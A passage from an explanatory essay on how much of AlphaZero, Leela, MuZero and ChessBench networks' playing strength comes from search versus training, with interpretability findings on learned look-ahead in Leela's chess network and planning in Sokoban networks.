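These results rule out a lookup table but are weaker evidence of how the network handles positions unlike the training data as a whole. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539. Ratings in the two games may not be directly comparable, but a drop of about 500 points is large for a variant in which the pieces move the same way.

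Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of its losses to bots. Even a player that blunders on only 1% of its moves will blunder at least once in about a third of 40-move games. In one game, the network strongly favoured capturing a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish and the masters rated its opponent's position as better. By its next move, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. A slightly deeper search using the same network might have caught the mistake before the capture.

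### Why a gap remains

Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether larger networks would close the gap with Stockfish or whether that would take a new design. Better labels alone seem unlikely to close it. When they gave Stockfish ten times as long for each label, the puzzle accuracy of a 9-million-parameter network fell from 84.0% to 83.3%. Tournament strength rose by about 60 Elo points per doubling in size between 9 and 136 million parameters, but by only 40 for the next doubling. If each further doubling added 40 points, matching Stockfish would take about ten more doublings, or nearly 300 billion parameters. This estimate is very rough because the ratings are uncertain.

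They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, because each layer is another step in which a network could carry out something like a search. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The results are noisy, as the drop at four layers shows, but more layers seem to help up to a point. This is what one would expect if the network performed some iterative computation, but deeper networks are often also better at tasks that don't involve planning.

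Part of the difficulty is probably that a network does the same amount of computation for every position, while a search can concentrate on the few moves that need careful calculation. Stockfish's ratings give some indication of how much this flexibility helps. The labelling setting forces Stockfish to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including obviously bad ones, and its tournament rating in that setting was 2711. When it could divide about the same total time per position freely among moves, its rating was 2935.

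### Networks trained on Leela's search

Later work has produced stronger search-free networks with much less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) replaced the convolutional network, which has trouble with long-range interactions between pieces, with a transformer. The transformer's strength depended heavily on how it represented each square's location on the board. In Monroe and colleagues' 2026 version, each of the 64 squares is a separate input, and which squares the network relates to each other depends on the arrangement of the pieces.

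They trained it on games from a 2024 self-play run of Leela Chess Zero, in which the search examined 600 positions per move. The network learned to predict the search's distribution over moves and the result of the game, which is very close to AlphaZero's own training except that it didn't generate new games as it improved. They then compared the network with the ChessBench networks:

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
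|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Highest policy probability | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Best value after each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | Best value among legal moves | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

(The Elo scale uses the ChessBench network's published rating as its fixed point, and its puzzle score is slightly lower than in the original study.)

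The first row is the most relevant to AlphaZero's policy network. The program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability, so nothing outside the network compares the results of different moves. It is still somewhat stronger than the largest ChessBench network, with a 56th of the computation. This addresses the concern that ChessBench's strength came from comparing moves one by one. Comparing moves adds about 90 Elo points to Chessformer but takes 20 times the computation.

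Monroe and colleagues also report that their networks reached almost the same strength whether the training games came from a search guided by a convolutional network or by another Chessformer. They conclude that the strength of the search matters far more than which network it uses. This fits the view that the policy network is a compressed record of planning. That compression in turn improves the search, as expert iteration predicts. In full engine play, replacing Leela's older convolutional network with Chessformer added more than 100 Elo points.

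### Exchanging training for search

If training stores the results of planning, a program with more training should need less search to play equally well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had these versions play each other. He then tested the 9×9 versions with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position in the search tree.

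For programs of equal strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold amount of compute during play. In other words:

compute during play ∝ (compute during training)^−1.18

If every node takes the same amount of compute, replacing a 64-node search with a single node would take about 34 times as much training. This tradeoff between training and search held down to a single node, where the search has no moves to compare and the program plays from the network alone.

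Jones was surprised that the exchange was so favourable, because he had expected compute during play to be much more effective. A search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's answers across all the positions it might meet. The results of training last for every later game, but training improves rare positions only slightly, and those are where a search has the most to add.

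Hex on a 9×9 board is also small enough for a network with a modest search to play almost perfectly after less than three hours of training on one graphics card. Jones found that the compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold each time the board gets one row and column larger. If that growth continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board, the size of a Go board, would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 one. So even if training can replace search at a similar rate in larger games, replacing all of it may take far too much compute.

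## What remains when the search is switched off

Jones compared programs with different amounts of training. A more direct experiment is to switch off a trained program's search and measure how well it plays. This removes only the search used in play, and the network keeps what it learned from the searches in training. To measure search's full contribution, researchers also have to train systems with less search.

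### The raw network in Go

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with and without search. Both versions used a network trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. The full program, which searched for five seconds per move, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which ran once per move and played the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055.

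A gap of 2,130 Elo points means the raw network should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody has played that many games, so the estimate depends on results against programs of intermediate strength, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The raw network is still a strong player. It is rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so its expected score against that version is about 37%. AlphaGo Fan used tree search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

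### Chess, and a search one move deep

Ruoss and colleagues included AlphaZero and Leela in the tournament for their ChessBench networks. There were eleven players, and each pair played 400 games from a range of standard openings, for a total of 22,000 games. AlphaZero and Leela each entered in three forms:

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
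| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Like the ChessBench players, the value-only players search one move deep, although Ruoss and colleagues list them as playing without search. In a position with 30 legal moves, they need 30 evaluations and a copy of the rules to work out the position after each move. Only the policy-only players choose a move without a step outside the network that compares outcomes.

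This one-step search adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Increasing the search to 400 simulations, about 13 times as many evaluations, adds another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela.

Leela's policy network alone is within 180 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can make up for much of an older program's search. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs with different designs and training. The rating Leela loses without search also depends on its opponents. It lost 566 points in the tournament and 396 against bots on Lichess. *Road to Perfection* and other studies treat Leela as a stand-in for AlphaZero, but by these figures Leela depends somewhat less on search than AlphaZero does.

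Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's network as convolutional, but the name and dimensions they give match those of a transformer that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) analyses. The ratings are therefore probably for a network that researchers have since examined for learned look-ahead.

### Measurements from 2026

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that learned by self-play with limited computing power. Its policy network alone is rated 1,658, and with 100,000 searches per move the program reaches 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

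*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a self-published study, used a small network trained on Stockfish's evaluations. The network's rating rose from 2448 without search to 2734 with 800 simulations and 2967 with 12,800. The margins of error are around 100 points, and the same policy network was rated only about 2150 against an earlier set of opponents. The gap between players on one scale is therefore more informative than any single rating.

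The programs in the next table used very different amounts of search, so the last column divides each gap by the number of times the simulations doubled, starting from one simulation. AlphaGo Zero's count is an estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 simulations in five seconds, based on a smaller version of its network that took 0.4 seconds for 1,600.

| Program | Search per move | Elo gained over policy-only play | Average gain per doubling |
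|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 2,130 | 150–160 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 693 | 80 |
| Leela (chess) | 400 simulations | 566 | 65 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 100,000 searches | 1,593 | 96 |
| Alsakka's program (chess) | 12,800 simulations | 519 | 38 |

Go programs seem to lose more rating points than chess programs when the search is switched off. This may be partly because strong chess players draw many games, which keeps their ratings closer together, while the version of Go that AlphaGo Zero played has no draws.

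Alsakka also found that a search one move deep made the program 34 points weaker than its policy network, and attributes this to the program capturing pieces without seeing the recapture. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it goes in the opposite direction from the results for AlphaZero and Leela. A one-step search can only be as good as the value network, which has to recognise a coming recapture from the position alone.

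### How much of MuZero's search is in its training

Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the number of simulations that a trained MuZero used at play time. With a single simulation, the search visits only the move with the highest prior, so the program plays the policy network's choice. MuZero still played well across the Atari games this way, and more search improved it only slightly. The researchers suggest that the policy network "has learned to internalise the benefits of search".

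The program with search stayed somewhat ahead of its own policy network throughout training in Ms. Pacman, and much further ahead in Go. Training depends on this gap, because if the network already matched its search, the visit counts would give it nothing new to learn.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search during training. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, though it did much better with more. They also trained a version without search, using Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly from experience. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

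Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search more carefully. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, with ten runs for each. The tasks were two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), a small Pacman game with random mazes, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated control problems, including Acrobot, in which the program has to swing a two-part pendulum upright and balance it. They rescaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

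The weakest version looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and chose all its moves from the policy network. Its median score was 46.7. Even this version still did some planning, because it compared the results of single actions. Other versions added deep search for computing the training targets, for choosing the training moves, or for both. These versions all played without search after training.

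| Task | Deep search for targets only | Deep search for training moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Small Pacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

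The two uses of search in training seem to help separately. Adding the gain from each to the weakest version gives

46.7 + 21.8 + 20.0 = 88.5

which is close to the 90.3 that Hamrick and colleagues measured for both together. Search at play time supplies the last 9.7 points. So about four fifths of the improvement over the weakest version comes from search in training, although medians over such different tasks can only give a rough share.

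Hamrick and colleagues found a strong benefit from search at play time only in Acrobot and Go, which the medians don't show. In 9×9 Go, full MuZero won 72% of games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, but it won 40% without search at play time. In Acrobot, the score fell from 620 to 203. In Sokoban, MuZero still solved 85% of puzzles without search, compared with 97% with it, and in Hero search made no difference.

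These figures may slightly overstate the loss, because some of the search-free MuZero's mistakes may come from choosing moves at random. It picked moves in proportion to their probabilities, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network always played its most probable move. Full MuZero also chose at random, but from visit counts that the program sharpened towards the top move as training went on.

The training searches did not have to be deep either. Hamrick and colleagues got reasonable results from searches limited to two steps, even in Sokoban and Go, though in Go the policy network kept improving as they allowed deeper searches.

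### Won games that do not end

Removing search weakens play, and it can also make a player look as if it has stopped trying. The ChessBench players sometimes reached overwhelming positions and then failed to win.

One cause was that the ChessBench networks see only the current position. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the networks have no way to detect that they are about to repeat one. Ruoss and colleagues had the program check each move against the game's history and score any move that completed a third repetition as a 50% chance of winning. This keeps the program from completing a third repetition when it has a better move, but it still can't plan ahead to avoid positions where the opponent can force a repetition.

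Search alone would not fix this, because it also needs the game history to recognise a repetition, which AlphaZero and Leela receive. MuZero's developers increased the chess history from eight positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

The other cause is that the training data rate every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, which is why a ChessBench network sometimes switches between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues note that it can even lose in this way, because small chances of a mistake add up in a longer game. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of spoiling the win on each move. If it wanders for 50 extra moves, the chance that it spoils the win at some point is

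1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%

An endgame table that records only whether a position is won has the same problem. A few more steps of search wouldn't necessarily solve it, because AlphaZero's scoring rule also gives quick and slow wins the same +1.

A program can miss a checkmate in one move even with hundreds of simulations, so putting off a win doesn't necessarily mean that it has no search. In the earlier example, where move A had a prior of 60% and move B had 5%, B needed a lead of about 0.048 to get as many visits as A in 800 simulations. If B gives checkmate and the value network estimates 0.99 after every other move, B's lead is only 0.01 and the program plays A. B would catch up only after around 20,000 simulations. The delay does no harm as long as the position stays won, and the value estimate should fall if a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule comes close.

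The same indifference may carry over to Leela's policy network, which learns from the visit counts of such searches. There seems to be no published count of how often it fails to finish won games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network playing from a single pass won all five games against a human rated over 2100. This is reassuring, but people often resign lost positions, so it does not show that the network can give checkmate reliably. A better test would start from positions that the endgame tables mark as won, have the network play against perfect defence, and count the draws with and without search.

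### When more search makes the program worse

In odds chess, one player starts without a knight, rook or queen. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela gets better at giving odds as it searches more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, its style starts to resemble that of the strongest ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds chess, so the developers have to limit the search to get the best results.

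This is probably because more simulations let the search find better replies for the opponent. Against perfect replies, a player who starts without a queen loses whatever it plays, so its moves differ little in value. But human opponents make mistakes, so the best move in practice is one that makes mistakes likely. A modified search that takes this into account gave Leela's odds-playing bots about 150 more rating points against people online.

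A program that searches less can be better at winning the actual game. Ordinary search looks for the best result against an opponent that plays like the program, which is a slightly different aim from beating the opponent it is facing.

### Lost competence or a lost goal

A lower rating does not by itself show that a program is less goal-directed, since club players usually try to win just as much as grandmasters do. On this view, AlphaZero's policy network, rated 1777, is a weaker player of the same kind as the full program, rated 2470.

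MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness does not cleanly separate how well a player calculates from how much it cares about winning. In a choice between a good move and a bad one, a player that picks the good move 99% of the time scores 0.64, and one that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.37. The weaker player scores lower whether it makes mistakes because it cannot calculate or because it cares less about winning.

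The pattern of mistakes might distinguish a weak aim from a lack of calculation, since a player with a weak aim should also go wrong in easy positions, while one that lacks calculation should mostly go wrong in difficult ones. But chess skill without search also involves more than one ability. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that one retrained version of a search-free network solved 96.8% of puzzles, up from 93.85%, yet its rating dropped by 258 points, so it scored only about a fifth of the points against the original. Puzzles always contain a winning move to find, unlike most positions in a real game, so a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at full games.

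MuZero's results in Hero are awkward for the view that the goal lies entirely in the search. On that view, switching off the search would remove the goal without changing the score. A defender of the structural definition can accept this, since Shah's table player also plays perfectly without a goal. But then having a goal, in that sense, makes no difference to how MuZero plays Hero under its usual rules.

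The four tests give a more useful answer than playing strength does, because a program can get weaker and still pass them all, or fail one and play just as well.

Without search, the Go and chess networks play at a high level in positions that never came up in training, and evidence from ChessBench rules out memory as the explanation.

A programmer can edit the rules of the game only in the search. If knights started moving like bishops, a policy-only player's network would keep suggesting the old knight moves, and the programmer could only delete the illegal ones. A value-only player would include the new moves, because it uses the rules to generate the positions it evaluates, but its evaluations would still be based on the old game.

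The same is true if the goal changes. A programmer can reverse the comparison in the value-only player with one edit, so that it picks the positions it rates worst for itself. The policy-only player has no such comparison to reverse. Making it play its least probable move would produce moves that the search rarely visited. Those are usually bad, but a player trying to lose would choose its moves differently. So removing the search not only weakens the program but also takes away its means of responding to a new rule or goal without retraining. Even the full program might not use those means well, since its search still depends on a value network trained for the old game.

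The remaining test is whether the program still compares outcomes internally, as the tree search does. The value-only player does, but only one move ahead. Programmers wrote no such comparison into the policy-only player. If its network does not compare outcomes in its weights, then by Hubinger and colleagues' definition it has no goal, and its Go rating of 3,055 comes only from a training process that had a goal. If the network does compare outcomes, then switching off the tree search did not remove all of the system's search.

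## Look-ahead learned inside chess networks

Several researchers have studied whether Leela's policy network compares lines of play internally, as the tree search does. They found good evidence that, in some difficult positions, the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move. The evidence that it compares the results of different lines is much weaker.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

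Leela's network has 15 layers, each working on the output of the one before, so there is room for a short calculation with several steps in a single pass. For each of the 64 squares, the network keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square on its own. Finally, the policy output scores each move from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square).

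*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could find the knight move by looking ahead if a middle layer recorded on h4 that a rook landing there would give checkmate, and a later layer copied this information to g6, where it would raise the knight move's score.

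The network could also find the move by recognising a pattern. Knight sacrifices next to a cramped king often work, and a network that had learned this could choose the right move without representing the rook's move. Both methods lead to the same move, but the activations should differ. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain the rook's move, and it should give the knight move a lower probability when an experimenter removes that information.

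This distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a network could learn a rule that uses information about a future move, such as that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4. Such a rule would differ from look-ahead mainly in being less general, so it matters whether the same mechanism works for other squares and longer lines.

The network in these studies is very probably T82, the Leela network rated 2292 without search in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional, and these experiments need a network with attention heads. But T82's name and dimensions match the transformer that Jenner and colleagues describe. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek also found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, that the transformer solves 88.6% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles, exactly the score that Ruoss and colleagues gave for Leela's policy network.

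### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the Lichess website, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both players. Every line was at least three moves long, counting each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's second.

They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules might be enough for those. They also removed those that the full network failed, since there would be no reason to expect the correct line in its activations. This left 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move is a sacrifice.

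### Replacing the activations of one square

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find which squares hold information that the network needs. For each puzzle, they made one small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the network no longer favoured the original solution. They saved the network's activations on the altered board, then ran it on the original board with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by the saved ones. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right move, that square must have held information about the original position that the move depended on.

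A large change to the board would affect nearly every activation and reveal little about look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. Such changes should have little effect on simple rules.

They measured the damage in log odds:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Patching the target square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds that the network gave to the right move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or 0.15, so a move that started at a probability of 50% would fall to 13%.

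For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. In the example, the empty square h4 therefore matters much more to the choice of the knight move than other squares do, although no piece will reach it until White's next turn.

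The order in which squares matter across the layers also fits look-ahead. Patching has its largest effect on the altered square in the early layers, on the third move's target in the middle layers, and on the first move's target in the late layers. The opponent's reply did not show a similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

### From the later move to the earlier one

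If the information starts on h4 and the decision happens on g6, some part of the network has to move it between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than the rest.

A head's attention pattern is a table of 64 × 64 entries that set how much information each square receives from every other. In L12H12, the entry that brings information from the third move's target to the first move's target was the largest of all 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues set this entry to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had much less effect.

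Just one of about 1.5 million attention entries can have this large an effect. In most puzzles, though, the reduction was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network works out what the third move would achieve. They identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way one type of piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, the rook heads could carry the information that a rook on h4 attacks the king. In the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving the move's target square, except to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

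This is the best evidence that consequences affect the choice, because the intervention hides what the future move does without hiding the move.

### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching shows that a square matters but not what information it contains. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict something from a network's activations. Their probe scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

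score(y) = (U × h_y) · (V × h_t)

Here h_y is the list of activations on square y, h_t is the list on the first move's target, and U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. The formula omits a constant that is the same for every square. An attention head uses the same kind of calculation to determine where to copy information from. A similar probe predicts which square the piece comes from.

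After layer 12, the probe found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles. A probe could in principle learn to solve puzzles by itself, so Jenner and colleagues also trained one on a copy of the network with random weights. That probe was right 15% of the time, so most of the original probe's accuracy must come from what the network learned.

The baseline does not show how the trained network uses this information. The probe might combine features the network computes for other reasons, such as which squares near the king are undefended. The probe and patching results are therefore much stronger evidence together than either is alone. The 92% figure also applies only to puzzles the network solves, which have one clear best line.

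### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move its accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz considers this close to the network's limit. Patching the fifth move's target had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others.

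In shorter lines too, the importance of each head depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. L12H12 is most important when the player moves a piece, the opponent captures it on its new square, and the player's next move goes to a different square, as in the example with the knight. When the three moves land on three different squares, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 is also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in the rest.

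This looks more like a set of specialised look-ahead methods than one general method. But L12H12 seems to respond to the same sequence of capture and follow-up whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, and a rule for one particular sacrifice wouldn't carry over like that. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

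Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves a probability of around a half each. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines.

It does suggest that the network represents both lines, but it is weak evidence that the network compares them. Suppose that two separate calculations give moves A and B the same score, so that each has a probability of 50%. Patching removes some of the support for B and lowers its score by 1. The probability of A is now

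e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 73%

although nothing in the calculation for A has changed. The probabilities have to add up to one, so weakening either line always helps the other.

Cruz's other results are also consistent with the network calculating each line separately. When both lines had the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head moved information within each line but not between them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which examines a newer Leela network, similarly finds that the calculations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. In one position from that study, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen capture. The researchers found that the network didn't favor the checkmate more strongly because it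 gave too much weight to one of White's defensive pawns.

### Solutions that the last layer drops

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network often fails to play a win it has found by looking ahead. They fed each layer's activations directly into the policy output, skipping the later layers, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the rating rose slowly to 1117 after layer 11, then to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268 for the full network. The rapid improvement starts at about the depth where L12H12 operates.

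In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. To ensure that the network could play out the win after the first move, they also required it to give every later move by the player a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played.

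The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and almost half of the lines ended in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that captures nothing and gives no check. In 63.4%, the correct move was still the top choice after the final layer's attention heads had run, and the final feed-forward step then changed the choice.

Look-ahead might have failed in these puzzles, with the right move appearing in a middle layer by luck. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues:

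- Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and by their criterion look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they tested.
- Setting the same single entry in L12H12 to zero again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

They also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the L12H12 entry displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other entry. Cutting the corresponding entry in a second head as well raised this to 44.4%. The share that depends on look-ahead may be higher, because information can also travel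 by other routes. Still, the right move stayed first in more than half of the puzzles after both cuts, which removed the look-ahead the researchers know how to remove.

### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe moves. This would be reasonable in most positions, where giving up a piece simply loses it. To measure it, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. A layer's preference for a term c is the average change in c over the moves m, weighted by the layer's move probabilities π(m):

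preference = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c now)

The early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, and the late layers gave more weight to protecting their own side.

They then directly weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated which direction of change in the activations would strengthen this preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, just before the final layer. On the standard set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which played no part in choosing the setting.

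The intervention is a good test of whether this preference affects the choice, since random changes to the activations helped much less. But it also solved 34.4% of the standard puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so it does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network bolder should help even if it has calculated nothing. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how closely each evaluation term tracks these types of move. Changing the terms that track them more closely did help somewhat more, but changing the preference about the opponent's threats helped more than this relationship predicts.

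Like the proxies discussed earlier, the preference for safety usually goes along with winning but sometimes conflicts with it. The final layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points, so what it learned is very useful overall.

### Whether two parts of the network disagree

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. This may not mean that one part of the network finds the answer while another fails to use it.

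But the value output produced these estimates in separate passes, each run on the position after the move had been played. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the puzzle position itself, its average estimate was a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. For solved puzzles, the average estimated chance of winning was 63.0%. So neither output identifies the win when the input is the puzzle position.

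The two outputs are even numerically consistent. If the network plays according to its policy, the chance of winning from a position should be the average of the chances after each move, weighted by the move probabilities. In the forgotten puzzles, the policy output gives the right move 16.9% on average, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%. This contributes

0.169 × 0.757 = 12.8%

and all the moves together give 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%.

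The real disagreements are between an intermediate layer and the final output, and between the estimate now and the estimate one move later. The network cannot resolve the second kind within a single pass, because it cannot put the move on the board and evaluate the result. The tree search does exactly this. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles, once with the ordinary policy and once with the policy from the layer before the last:

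| Positions searched | Solved with the final layer's policy | Solved with the previous layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row follows from how the puzzles were selected. In the other rows, search corrects the policy, but it has to evaluate more positions because the final layer gives the right move a low prior probability.

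With the settings that Leela uses to produce training data, the search stopped after a median of 861 visits and put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, so the mistake doesn't come from a wrong training target. More probably, the network generalized a habit from common positions to rare ones.

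It is hard to say that the network has decided to prefer safety to winning, because the same network, used inside a search, supplies the estimates that lead the program back to the sacrifice.

Lovering and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero as it trained on Hex and found that the search discovered concepts of the game before the network encoded them. We should expect this if the network learns by copying the search. Leela's network similarly learned from games in which an earlier network guided the search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed version of the search's.

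### Planning in Sokoban networks

Networks can also learn to plan without copying a search. Researchers have found more detailed evidence of planning in networks that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no search at any stage. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) summarise the earlier work in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Guez and colleagues introduced the network design in 2019 and argued from its behaviour that it plans. For example, it can handle puzzles with more boxes than it trained on, and it solves 4.7% more puzzles if it receives the first image ten times before it acts. In 2025, Bush and colleagues used probes to find a plan in the network's activations and showed that the plan affects its actions. They suggested that the network plans forwards from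 the boxes and backwards from the targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. The network's hidden state, which it carries from one step of the game to the next, consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square, usually in one particular direction. Erasing the stored contents of the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they edited the channels for box and player movement to indicate a different move, the network made that move 88.1% of the time.

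The plan grows in steps:

1. The network marks short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each segment by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

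The weights that extend the paths encode how each move changes a position. This information is part of a model of the environment, even though the network was trained with a model-free method. Sutton and Barto's comparison of model-free methods with habits is therefore a poor guide to what a network contains after training.

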